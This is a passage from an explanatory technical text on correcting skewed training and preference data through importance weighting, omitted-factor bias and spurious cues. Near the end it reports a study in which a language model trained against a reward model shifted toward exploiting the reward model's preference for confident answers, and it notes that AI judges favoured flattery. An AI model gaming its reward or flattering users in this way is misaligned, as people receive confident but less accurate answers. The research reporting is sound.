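Separate weights for 155,577 examples cannot be applied to new data. Driss and colleagues therefore also tested weights that depend on an example's embedding $\phi(z)$, which comes from a pretrained text model:

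$$w(z) = \log\!\left(1 + e^{\,\phi(z)^\top \psi + \psi_0}\right).$$

The embedding has 4,608 numbers, a third for the prompt and a third for each of the two responses. The method learns only the coefficients $\psi$ and the constant $\psi_0$, however large the data set is. The main STEM test used separate weights, but embedding weights did about equally well in a smaller comparison. Embedding weights learned with the smallest model on 50,000 comparisons also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters, even when the researchers applied the weights to more than 100,000 new comparisons.

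Two examples with the same embedding always get the same weight. Suppose all the company's users write in English and its two groups differ in occupation instead of language, with the same shares and preferences as before. If the text contains no sign of occupation, embedding weights cannot favour either group. A partial sign corrects only part of the skew. If a turn of phrase appears in prompts from 80% of the under-represented group and 20% of the other, density ratios based on that phrase lower the estimate only from 67% to 65%. Even if the company discarded every comparison without the phrase, the estimate would be 61%, still above the correct 55%.

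### Skew in the trusted set

Any method that tunes weights on trusted data treats that data as the target, including any skew in it. If English-language users supplied 80% of the company's trusted comparisons, the longer answer would win 64% of them, and successful weights would train the reward model to predict that the longer answer wins 64% of the time. The validation loss would still be low, because the validation data would have the same skew.

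Trusted sets usually come from narrow sources. Expert, one of the targets in Driss and colleagues' experiments, is a subset of Arena's own comparisons, chosen for its sophisticated prompts. Habits that Arena's voters share across topics would therefore appear in both the training data and the target.

Weights learned from a small trusted set can also overfit it. With 3,000 Expert pairs as the target and all 155,577 comparisons for training, the first few weight updates lowered the test loss and later ones raised it. The researchers limited the overfitting by using another 100 examples to decide when to stop. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent or incorrect validation labels could lead DORM to poor weights. Their RewardBench score rose from 90.2% to 91.5% when they enlarged the validation set from 3,500 to 10,000 examples.

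### Biases that every group shares

Reweighting can change how much each group counts, but not what its members chose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied preferences for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. It examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data. When only one of two answers was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

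These figures alone do not prove a bias, since answers with jargon may be better in other ways. The researchers therefore used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and asked three people to judge each pair. A majority of the three preferred the version with jargon in only 20.9% of the pairs, but reward models trained on Skywork preferred it in 47.5%. For the longer version, the figures were 33.7% and 60.1%. The reward models favoured flattery slightly less often than people did, whereas AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Each feature had only 100 pairs, so the figures are rough.

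Suppose, for illustration, that jargon adds nothing and a fair judge would choose it 21% of the time. Let $s_g$ be the share of group $g$'s verdicts that favour jargon, $p_g$ the group's share of the data and $w_g \ge 0$ its weight. The weighted share can never fall below the lowest share in any group:

$$\frac{\sum_g w_g\, p_g\, s_g}{\sum_g w_g\, p_g} \ \ge\ \min_g s_g.$$

If one group of annotators chooses jargon 50% of the time and another 60%, any weighting of the groups gives a rate between 50% and 60%, far above 21%. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not compare groups of annotators, so we don't know how widely people share each bias. Dividing annotators into finer groups helps only if some of those groups are less biased. Weights that depend only on the prompt and responses don't change the proportion of verdicts for any given pair, and a flexible reward model will learn that proportion.

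Weights that depend on the verdict, like those at the start of the previous section, can change the average, but only if the developers already know the unbiased share. They also would not distinguish mistaken verdicts from sound ones. If annotators always chose the jargon for some type of pair, there would be no opposite verdicts to give more weight.

A trusted set can supply the missing information only if its labels are free of the bias. Driss and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that choosing a subset of the training data can remove the effect of systematic label errors. In their construction, about half of the training labels and all of the trusted labels are correct. The proof works because the method can find a clean subset, and no such subset exists when a bias affects every label.

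Bharadwaj and colleagues add new examples instead of reweighting the old ones. They take a pair in which neither answer has the unwanted feature and ask a language model to add it to the rejected answer. The original winner stays preferred in the new pair. This label is sound as long as the feature does not improve the answer, which the researchers judge themselves rather than learn from the data. After fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, the reward models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 points for vagueness. It fell by 3 points for length, which was within the margin of error. For flattery and lists, where the models had not been more biased than people, disagreement rose by about 4 and 5 points, also within the margin of error.

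Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change the reward model after training. Its final layer computes a score $w_r^\top h$ from the network's internal representation $h$. For each attribute, such as length or confidence, they find a direction $C$ in which the representation varies with that attribute, and reduce the layer's dependence on it:

$$w_r' = w_r - \lambda\,\frac{w_r^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C.$$

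With $\lambda = 1$, the edited weights ignore the direction $C$. Across five reward models, combining several such edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, a test in which style conflicts with correctness, while the better of two fine-tuning methods reached 56.7%. The program chooses edits for a new data set without seeing any verdicts from it, but it can choose only from attributes the researchers listed beforehand.

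## Does the correction still work when a bias lies outside the factors?

Importance weights correct only for the factors used to compute them. If the training data also differ from the target in some other way, an error can remain after weighting, and it can be larger than the error in the unweighted data.

The company in the running example weighted its comparisons by language and estimated that the longer answer would win 55% of the time. Suppose its users also differ in expertise, which the company does not record. Experts make up 20% of each language group in the data but 60% of each group in the target population.

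| Users | Share of data | Share of target | Prefer the longer answer | Weight by language | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-language novices | 72% | 20% | 75% | 0.556 | 0.278 |
| English-language experts | 18% | 30% | 50% | 0.556 | 1.67 |
| Other novices | 8% | 20% | 45% | 5 | 2.5 |
| Other experts | 2% | 30% | 20% | 5 | 15 |

In the company's records, the longer answer still wins 70% of English-language comparisons and 40% of the others, but it would win only 45% of comparisons in this target population. The raw figure of 67% is 22 points too high, and weighting by language cuts the error to 10 points.

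The standard error does not reflect this bias. With language weights it is 2.6 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 50% to 60% and excludes the true value. More comparisons from the same source would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

### A formula for the remaining bias

Let $z$ stand for the included factors and $u$ for the omitted factor. The company uses the weight $w = q(z)/p(z)$, while the correct weight is $w^* = q(z,u)/p(z,u)$. If overlap and ignorability hold once $u$ is included, the correct weights recover the target risk exactly. The bias of the weighted loss is therefore

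$$\mathbb{E}_p[w\,\ell] - \mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_p[(w - w^*)\,\ell] = \mathrm{Cov}_p(w - w^*,\ \ell).$$

The last step holds because both sets of weights average 1, so their difference averages 0. The bias is the covariance between the loss and the error in the weights, $\varepsilon = w - w^*$. The bias is positive when the examples with too much weight tend to have high losses.

The same formula applies to an estimated share, with the outcome $Y$ in place of the loss. Here $Y$ is 1 if the longer answer won and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each group's share of the data by its weight error and its preference rate gives

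$$0.72(0.278)(0.75) - 0.18(1.111)(0.50) + 0.08(2.5)(0.45) - 0.02(10)(0.20) = 0.10.$$

Novices get too much weight and like long answers more than experts do, so the estimate is 10 points too high.

Hartman and Huang (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, rewrote this covariance to separate what an analyst can measure from what they have to guess:

$$\text{bias} = \rho\,\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(Y)\cdot \mathrm{var}(w)\cdot \frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}, \qquad R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{var}(w^*)}, \qquad \rho = \mathrm{cor}(\varepsilon, Y).$$

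All the variances and the correlation refer to the training distribution. The derivation uses the fact that $w$ is the average of $w^*$ among examples with the same $z$. The error $\varepsilon$ therefore averages zero within each group and is uncorrelated with $w$, so $\mathrm{var}(w^*) = \mathrm{var}(w) + \mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)$. It follows that $\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{var}(w)\,R^2/(1-R^2)$. The derivation also uses the fact that a covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, used the same decomposition of $\mathrm{var}(w^*)$ to study whether experimental results carry over to a wider population.

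The company can calculate two of the four terms. The variance of the outcome is 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.22, and the variance of the language weights is 1.78. If either variance were larger, the estimate would be more sensitive to an omitted factor.

The other two terms depend on the omitted factor. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the correct weights that the included factors don't explain. It is 0 if the omitted factor would not change the weights and approaches 1 if it accounts for almost all their variance. Here the correct weights have a variance of 4.56 and the errors have a variance of 2.78, so $R^2$ is $2.78/4.56 = 0.61$.

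The term $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors in the weights and the outcome. In the example, a correlation of only 0.13 produces a bias of 10 points. Such correlations are usually small when the outcome is a single yes-or-no verdict, because verdicts vary widely even among similar users. A low correlation is therefore not a good reason to dismiss an omitted factor.

If all the weights are equal, $\mathrm{var}(w)$ is 0 and $R^2$ is 1, so the formula is undefined. In that case, Hartman and Huang use $\rho\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(Y)\,\mathrm{var}(w^*)}$, which gives the raw error of 22 points. The version with $R^2$ also assumes that $w$ is the correct density ratio for the included factors. For clipped or badly estimated weights, only the covariance version holds, provided the weights average 1.

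In training, the omitted factor biases the gradient of the loss, which pushes the model's parameters in the wrong direction. The simple reward model from the first section, with its single bonus for longer answers, would learn a bonus of 0.71 from the raw data and 0.20 from the language-weighted data, while the correct bonus is −0.20. Weighting brings the bonus closer to the correct value but leaves it with the wrong sign, so a policy would still learn to lengthen answers for users who mostly prefer short ones.

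### Why an outcome model does not help

The bias can also be written as a product of two errors. *Long Story Short* (2021) derives this form for a broad class of causal estimates, and *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) applies it to selected samples. In the notation used here,

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_p\big[(w - w^*)\,(g^* - g)\big],$$

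where $g^*$ is the average outcome given both $z$ and $u$, and $g$ is the average given $z$ alone. The bias is zero if the omitted factor changes only the weights or only the outcome.

The doubly robust methods described earlier rely on a similar product, since they need only the weights or the outcome model to be right. An omitted factor can make both wrong. If the company predicts the verdict from language, it gets 70% and 40%, and averaging these over the target population gives 55% again. Combining that prediction with the language weights also gives 55%. All three estimates leave out expertise, so their agreement does not show that 55% is correct.

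### When weighting increases the error

In a variant of this example, English-language novices prefer the longer answer 80% of the time and English-language experts 30%. Among the other users, novices prefer it 50% of the time and experts never do. Experts still supply 20% of the comparisons in each language group, so the company's records again show 70% for English-language users and 40% for the others. But the product is now for novices only, so the true share is 65%, the average of 80% and 50%.

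| | Target with 60% experts | Target with novices only |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 45% | 65% |
| Raw estimate | 67% | 67% |
| Estimate weighted by language | 55% | 55% |
| Error due to the language skew | +12 points | +12 points |
| Error due to the expertise skew | +10 points | −10 points |
| $R^2$ | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| $\rho$ | 0.13 | −0.26 |

In the novices-only case, the two skews nearly cancel in the raw data. Correcting for language removes only one of them, so the error grows from 2 points to 10. Hartman and Huang note that weighting typically reduces bias when the weighting variables are correlated with the outcome, but can also increase it.

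The company cannot tell which case it is in, because its records and its forecast of future languages are identical in both. Yet the right answer is 45% in one and 65% in the other. A partial correction does not avoid the problem. Clipping the weights at 2 gives 61.4%, which is better than the full correction for the novices-only target and worse for the target with 60% experts.

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, found the same kind of harm in a simulation. The task was to predict a number from an input, and examples with high inputs rarely got into the training data. Whether an example got in also depended on an unrecorded variable whose correlation with the noise in the outcome was as high as 0.9. The few examples with high inputs that got in therefore tended to have unusually high outcomes.

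When the unrecorded variable was most strongly correlated with the outcome, unweighted prediction intervals that should have contained 90% of outcomes contained 64.4% in the under-represented region. Importance weights based on the exact probability of selection given the recorded variables reduced coverage to 43.1% and raised the average error from 0.44 to 0.68. The largest weights went to the examples least likely to be selected, whose outcomes were also the most distorted. These problems did not occur when the unrecorded variable was unrelated to the outcome.

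### When is an omitted factor harmless?

An omitted factor does no harm if it is unrelated to selection among examples with the same included factors. The weights already in use are then correct, and $R^2$ is 0. If experts made up 20% of each language group in both the target and the data, the company's 55% would be right, however much experts and novices disagreed.

An omitted variable is also harmless if it is unrelated to the loss, given the included factors, because $\rho$ is then 0. For example, left-handed users might be badly under-represented among the company's comparisons without affecting the estimate. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) makes the same point about comparisons of treated and untreated groups. An imbalance in an omitted variable causes no bias if the variable does not explain the outcome, although including it may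 still improve precision.

This condition applies to one loss at a time, and training changes the loss on each example. A factor unrelated to preferences about length may affect preferences about humour or politeness. A reward model learns all these preferences from the same comparisons, so the weights would have to account for every factor that affects any of them.

An omitted factor does little harm if the included factors predict it well. Hartman and Huang's example is interest in politics, which affects both whether people answer a survey and how they vote. If age and education largely explain political interest, weighting by age and education corrects most of the bias from omitting it. The remaining bias comes only from the part of the omitted factor that the included factors don't explain.

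A weak proxy, such as the turn of phrase in the previous section, removes only a small part of the error. If the proxy is instead technical vocabulary that appears in 95% of prompts from experts and 5% of those from novices, in both the data and the target, weighting by language and vocabulary together reduces the 10-point error to 2.7 points.

The proxy must also relate to the omitted factor in the same way in the target population as in the data. If every English-language user in the data were a novice, language would predict expertise perfectly among those users. But if the target population included English-language experts, overlap would fail, and no weights could represent those experts because the data would contain none.

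### Why a learned factor may miss the bias

Learned factors can still miss a bias, even though nobody has to name them in advance. The debiasing autoencoder learns only what helps it reconstruct an image, and a property can affect the loss while changing very few pixels. The chest drains in the X-ray example are thin tubes, but whether a patient had one made a large difference to the classifier's accuracy.

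Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured this mismatch on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. A classifier reached 45% accuracy when they kept only the directions of greatest variation, which account for 90% of the pixel variance. Accuracy was 55% when they kept only the directions of least variation, which account for 20%. An autoencoder with few latent variables learns the high-variance directions first, so it may never learn the more useful ones.

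More data may not solve this. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) studied linear models of data that mix useful features with irrelevant noise. With enough examples, a supervised model learns to ignore the noise. A model trained to reconstruct its input does so only if the random alterations made to the inputs during training resemble the noise closely enough. These results concern linear models, and neither paper tested the debiasing autoencoder, whose encoder also learns from face labels. Still, the results show that good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latent variables include the factor that matters.

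#### Factors that are not in the input

No encoder can extract a factor that leaves no trace in the input. In preference data, the annotator's identity is often such a factor. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what anonymous forced choices can reveal about the people who made them. An even split between two responses could mean that each annotator chooses at random each time, that half firmly prefer one response and half the other, or that none has a preference and the form made them pick one. The data would be exactly the same in all three cases.

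Saravanan and colleagues prove that for any two such explanations, every test that uses only these data is wrong at least half the time under one of them. The explanations call for different responses, since a company might average out random noise but would want to serve two firmly opposed groups differently.

Asking the same annotator twice can separate lasting differences between people from passing ones. Code the two choices as +1 and −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance between annotators in their average choice. Then

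$$P(\text{two annotators disagree}) - P(\text{one annotator disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

In the case with 60% experts in the target, two randomly chosen English-language users from the data disagree 42% of the time. If all novices share one preference rate and all experts another, a user who judges the same pair twice gives different verdicts 40% of the time. The two-point gap is hard to detect, because reducing the standard error of the 40% to one point takes about 2,400 repeated judgements. Comparing the two rates also assumes that a user's memory of the first verdict doesn't affect the second. A gap would show that users differ, but not that expertise is the reason or that the target has more experts.

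#### Factors that matter only in combination

Weights can also cover every relevant factor and still fail to correct skew in how the factors combine, as with the debiasing autoencoder's separate histograms. Suppose the target has equal numbers of four kinds of user, while the data consist of 40% English-language novices, 10% English-language experts, 10% other novices and 40% other experts. Weights based on language and expertise separately are then all 1, so they leave the skew unchanged.

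This causes bias only when the interaction between factors affects both selection and the outcome. With the preference rates in the first table, expertise lowers the share preferring the longer answer by 25 points in both language groups, so the longer answer wins 47.5% of the time in both the data and the target. But if the four groups preferred it 80%, 50%, 50% and 60% of the time, the data would give 66% and the target 60%. Election polls have had this problem. Hartman and Huang cite earlier work which found that pollsters needed to weight by combinations of race, region and education, not just each one separately.

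### Two explanations for the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, without further assumptions or information, an algorithm cannot discover from the training data which features are unreliable. They considered data pooled from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, with no record of which environment each example came from. Unlike a stable feature, a spurious one has a relation to the label that changes between environments.

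The counterexample uses images of digits, split between two environments of equal size. Each image has two features, shape and colour, and the table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

| | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, first and second environment | 75%, 75% | 80%, 70% |
| Colour, first and second environment | 80%, 90% | 85%, 85% |
| Shape, mixed data | 75% | 75% |
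| Colour, mixed data | 85% | 85% |

The two processes match on more than these averages. Under each process, colour and shape both agree with the label in 63.75% of the mixed data, only colour agrees in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. The label and the two features therefore have the same joint distribution under both, and no amount of data can distinguish the processes.

The processes nevertheless require opposite weights. Suppose the spurious cue agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the target distribution. For a training image whose shape agrees with its label but whose colour does not, the correct importance weight is 0.9 / 0.15 = 6 if shape is stable and 0.1 / 0.75 = 0.13 if colour is stable.

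Lin and colleagues prove a theorem that extends this example to any such mixture in which the spurious features are related to the label. The same distribution of inputs and labels could always have come from a different set of stable features, one that includes at least some of the original spurious ones. An algorithm that is given only those inputs and labels must return the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

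They then built an image data set for each process and tested the trained models on data where the spurious cue matched the label 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

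EIIL, which infers environments from a first model's errors, relied on shape in both data sets. Colour is the better predictor in the mixed data, so the first model depends on it, and EIIL treats whatever that model depends on as spurious. Relying on shape was right for the first data set but wrong for the second. Standard training relied on colour, so it did well only on the second. Only invariant risk minimisation, which penalises features whose relation to the label varies between environments, did well on both, but it was given the environment labels.

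Such methods can still work despite the theorem. Lin and colleagues suggest that the methods have succeeded on benchmarks because their assumptions happened to hold there. In Waterbirds, for example, the background is both the easier feature to learn and the unreliable one. But nobody can confirm this from the training data, so the knowledge has to come from another source.

A 2023 paper on graph data, *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, similarly found that two methods for inferring environments failed to recover them when two environments could be mixed to give identical training distributions. In that case, both methods also did worse than standard training.

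### What extra information can restore

Lin and colleagues propose using auxiliary information, such as when or where someone took a photograph, to divide the data into environments. Their method chooses the division that makes the spurious features look as unstable as possible. In the digit example, if the first environment came from one year and the second from the next, the dates would show that colour's agreement with the label had risen from 80% to 90% while shape's had stayed at 75%.

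The auxiliary information must meet two conditions. It must provide no further information about the label once the stable features are known, and each spurious feature's relation to the label must differ across some division of the data based on the auxiliary information. Under the paper's other assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient. EIIL violates the first condition because it uses the labels to divide the data, which can make even a stable feature look unstable.

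In a test on CelebA, the task was to recognise smiles and the spurious cue was gender. The researchers withheld the gender labels but gave their method other annotations, such as age and glasses. With one annotation, worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as with standard training. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation reached 75.0% using the true gender labels. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which may be partly a result of smiling, so it is doubtful that all seven met the first condition.

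These conditions may be hard to check. The 2023 paper on graphs argues that auxiliary information is often unavailable or expensive for graphs, and that developers cannot verify that it meets the requirements without more assumptions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, responded by looking for suitable information within the input itself. Their method, TIVA, divides the data using features that are statistically independent of the label, and developers can test for independence directly.

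TIVA does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because it adds assumptions. The input must contain features that are independent of the label but still reveal changes in every spurious feature. The digit example has no such third feature, so TIVA could not solve it. The proof also assumes that variables are independent in the data because they have no causal connection, not because two effects happen to cancel.

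Even correct environment labels may not be enough. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the spurious features behave alike in every environment, the stable features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In one setting, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between environments, so halving the difference requires four times as much data. A few very different sources can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

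Economists have another way to correct for an unrecorded cause of selection, which James Heckman published in 1979. It models selection and the outcome together. If the unrecorded influences on both follow a joint normal distribution, the average outcome among selected examples is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, v, s=1] = f(x) + r\,\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the relationship in the whole population, $r$ is the correlation between the unrecorded influences, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcome. $\Phi(t)$ is the probability of selection under a standard normal distribution, and $\varphi(t)$ is the corresponding density. In Howe's simulation, with $r = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the outcomes of selected examples are on average 0.93 too high when the chance of selection is 5%, but only 0.05 too high when it is 95%.

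The method works reliably only with an instrument, $v$, a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. The company could create one by randomly varying how prominently it asks users to compare answers. If the share preferring the longer answer changed with the prominence of the request, that would suggest that respondents differ from non-respondents. With an instrument, Howe's version of the method raised coverage in the under-represented region to 88.9%, close to the intended 90%, and almost eliminated the average error. Without one, coverage was 40.3% and the average error was 0.78.

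## What happened in practice when a factor was left out?

Developers can rarely compute the bias from an omitted factor, because they have no record of the factor. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a data set with two known cues and hiding one from the method they are testing.

### Two cues in UrbanCars

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, did this with UrbanCars, a set of composite photographs that each show a car against a background, with a second object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training set, 95% of each type appear on a matching background, such as an alley for urban cars or a forest road for country cars, and 95% appear beside a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for urban cars or a cow for country cars. Background and object are independent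 within each type, so of the 4,000 training images of each type, about 3,610 match on both, 190 have only a mismatched background, 190 have only a mismatched object, and 10 have both mismatched.

The researchers computed average accuracy by weighting each group of test images by these training proportions. The background gap is how many points accuracy falls below that average on test images where only the background is mismatched. The object gap is the same measure for images where only the object is mismatched, and the combined gap is for images where both are mismatched.

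The researchers tested four methods that need group labels. The table below covers two of them, group DRO and balanced subsampling, which discards images until all groups are the same size. To imitate developers who know about only one cue, they gave each method labels for that cue alone and used the same labels to decide when to stop training. Standard training used the labels only to decide when to stop. The figures are averages over six runs. The last column, calculated from the other four, shows what the accuracy would be if all four combinations of cues were equally common.

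| Labels | Method | Average accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Accuracy, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Standard training | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 | 75% |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 | 75% |
| Background | Subsampling | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 75% |
| Object | Standard training | 97.6% | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 | 74% |
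| Object | Group DRO | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 | 74% |
| Object | Subsampling | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 | 64% |
| Both | Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 | 74% |
| Both | Group DRO | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 84% |
| Both | Subsampling | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 68% |

Subsampling with only background labels removed the background gap but widened the object gap from 11.3 to 36.4 points. Subsampling with only object labels widened the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points. Accuracy on images where only the background was mismatched fell from 82% to 33%, worse than guessing. Accuracy was 31% when the object was mismatched too, so the network was largely classifying images by their background.

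Subsampling by background keeps about 200 images of each type of car on each kind of background. The background then no longer predicts the type of car, but the object still matches the car in 95% of the 800 images. Weights based on the background alone have the same flaw. For a target with equal groups, the correct weight is the background's density ratio times the object's. The object's ratio is 10 when the object doesn't match the car, so leaving it out gives each of those images a tenth of the weight it should have.

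With either set of labels alone, both methods still improved accuracy on images with two mismatched cues, from about 29% to between 31% and 57%. All four results would count as successes on a benchmark that reports only the worst group. But if the four combinations of matched and mismatched cues were equally common in use, three of the corrections would have left average accuracy about the same, and the fourth would have lowered it by ten points.

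Having labels for both cues helped most. With them, group DRO cut the combined gap from 69.2 to 16.4 points and raised accuracy on equal groups to 84%. Subsampling left even smaller gaps but was less accurate overall, because the smallest of the eight groups has about ten images, and cutting every group to that size leaves only about 80 of the original 8,000.

### Label-free methods on the same images

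Methods that infer the groups from a first model's errors also narrowed one gap but widened the other. The table shows how many epochs the first model was trained for.

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
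| EIIL, 1 epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, 2 epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

One extra epoch of training changed which cue the methods corrected. After the first epoch, a standard network's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation images and with the object in 60.6%. After the second, both figures were about 71%. A first model's errors therefore depend on when its training stops, and no single stopping time revealed both cues.

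The researchers also tried Just Train Twice with first models trained for 40 to 60 epochs, the range that had worked on Waterbirds, but the results barely differed from those of standard training. They added a second biased network to Learning from Failure, hoping that each network would pick up a different cue, but this did not improve the results. For all these methods, the researchers used validation labels for both cues to choose when to stop the final training, which helped the results somewhat.

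### Why one gap widens while the worst case improves

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derived this pattern from a simple linear model. Suppose cue $j$ matches the label in a share $\rho_j$ of the training data, and the cues are independent within each class. The cue then adds $s_j = \log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$ to the score of the correct class when it matches and subtracts the same amount when it does not. The property that defines the class, here the shape of the car, has a strength $s_c$ of the same form. Once a correction has made some cues uninformative, the margin for a group of images is

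$$M = s_c + \sum_{\substack{\text{uncorrected,}\\ \text{matching}}} s_j - \sum_{\substack{\text{uncorrected,}\\ \text{mismatched}}} s_j,$$

and the model classifies the group correctly if $M$ is positive.

In UrbanCars, each cue has a strength of log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9. If the car's shape alone identified its type 90% of the time, the shape's strength would be 2.2. On images where only the object is mismatched, the background cancels the object's effect, so the margin is 2.2. Correcting for the background removes that offset, and the margin falls to −0.7. On images where both cues are mismatched, the same correction raises the margin from −3.7 to −0.7. In this model, correcting for more cues can lower accuracy on some groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy.

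Alavi studied corrections that edit images, for example by swapping backgrounds at random. Exact weights would have the same effect in the model above, because they also make the background uninformative without changing the other cues. But once a network fits every training example, weights lose much of their effect, while edited images still change what the network has to fit.

Tests with more cues gave larger effects. Alavi added four artificial cues, such as a coloured border, to small photographs of cats and dogs, and made each cue match the label 95% of the time. Correcting one more cue lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average in groups where that cue matched the label and an uncorrected one did not. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0% with no correction to 70.9% with all four cues corrected. In a version with eight cues, correcting four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images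 where only some of the other four were mismatched.

In the four-cue test, group DRO reached only 34.4% accuracy on the worst group, even with group labels, and Just Train Twice reached 0.2%. All four cues are mismatched in about six images per million, so a training set of 8,000 would usually contain no such images. The overlap condition therefore fails in practice, even though every cue is recorded.

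The side effects were much smaller when the network could recognise the object well. Alavi fine-tuned a pretrained network on bird photographs in which both the background and a watermark were cues. Correcting only the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on images where only the watermark was mismatched, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Correcting only the watermark lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on images where only the background was mismatched, but raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%. Correcting both raised it to 98.2%. In a new run on UrbanCars, Just Train Twice widened the object gap to 16.4 points but raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2%.

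### A cue that nobody had planted

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, widely used in computer vision. Li and colleagues noticed that many of its training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and that networks use the watermark to recognise cartons. They added a similar watermark to all the validation images and called the result ImageNet-W, on which a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across a wide range of models was 10.7 percentage points, and even the accuracy of a model trained on two billion captioned images dropped by 3.6.

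Label-free methods did not find this cue. When the researchers retrained only a network's last layer, the watermark lowered accuracy by 25.4 points with standard training, 26.4 with Just Train Twice and 33.5 with EIIL. Correcting for a different cue, texture, seemed to increase reliance on the watermark. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points before the texture correction and by 36 after it, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the difference is three images. Once the researchers knew about the watermark, they could train on images with random watermarks, which cut the drop in accuracy from 25.4 points to 5.8.

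### Language models

The closest tests on language models are only indirect evidence, because they corrected one bias by means other than reweighting. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to earn high scores from a reward model, with a penalty for every token. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but it also raised the model's average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

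Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to optimization pressure shifting from one flaw in the reward model to another. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, and a length penalty discourages hedging, which makes answers longer. Brevity may also have reduced accuracy somewhat, since a shorter answer leaves less room to work through a question. But accuracy on multiple-choice questions and a measure of flattery did not change.

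Curating the preference data can have side effects too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics questions. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, were worse at recognising a correct answer when it was long.

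Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three language models with DPO on questions about gender stereotypes and tested them on other attributes, such as age, religion and physical appearance. Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models, but accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, where the right answer is that the text does not say, fell significantly in all three. Some of the overall gains may reflect practice with the question format, because the training and test questions came from the same benchmark and one model had often failed to give a valid answer before training.

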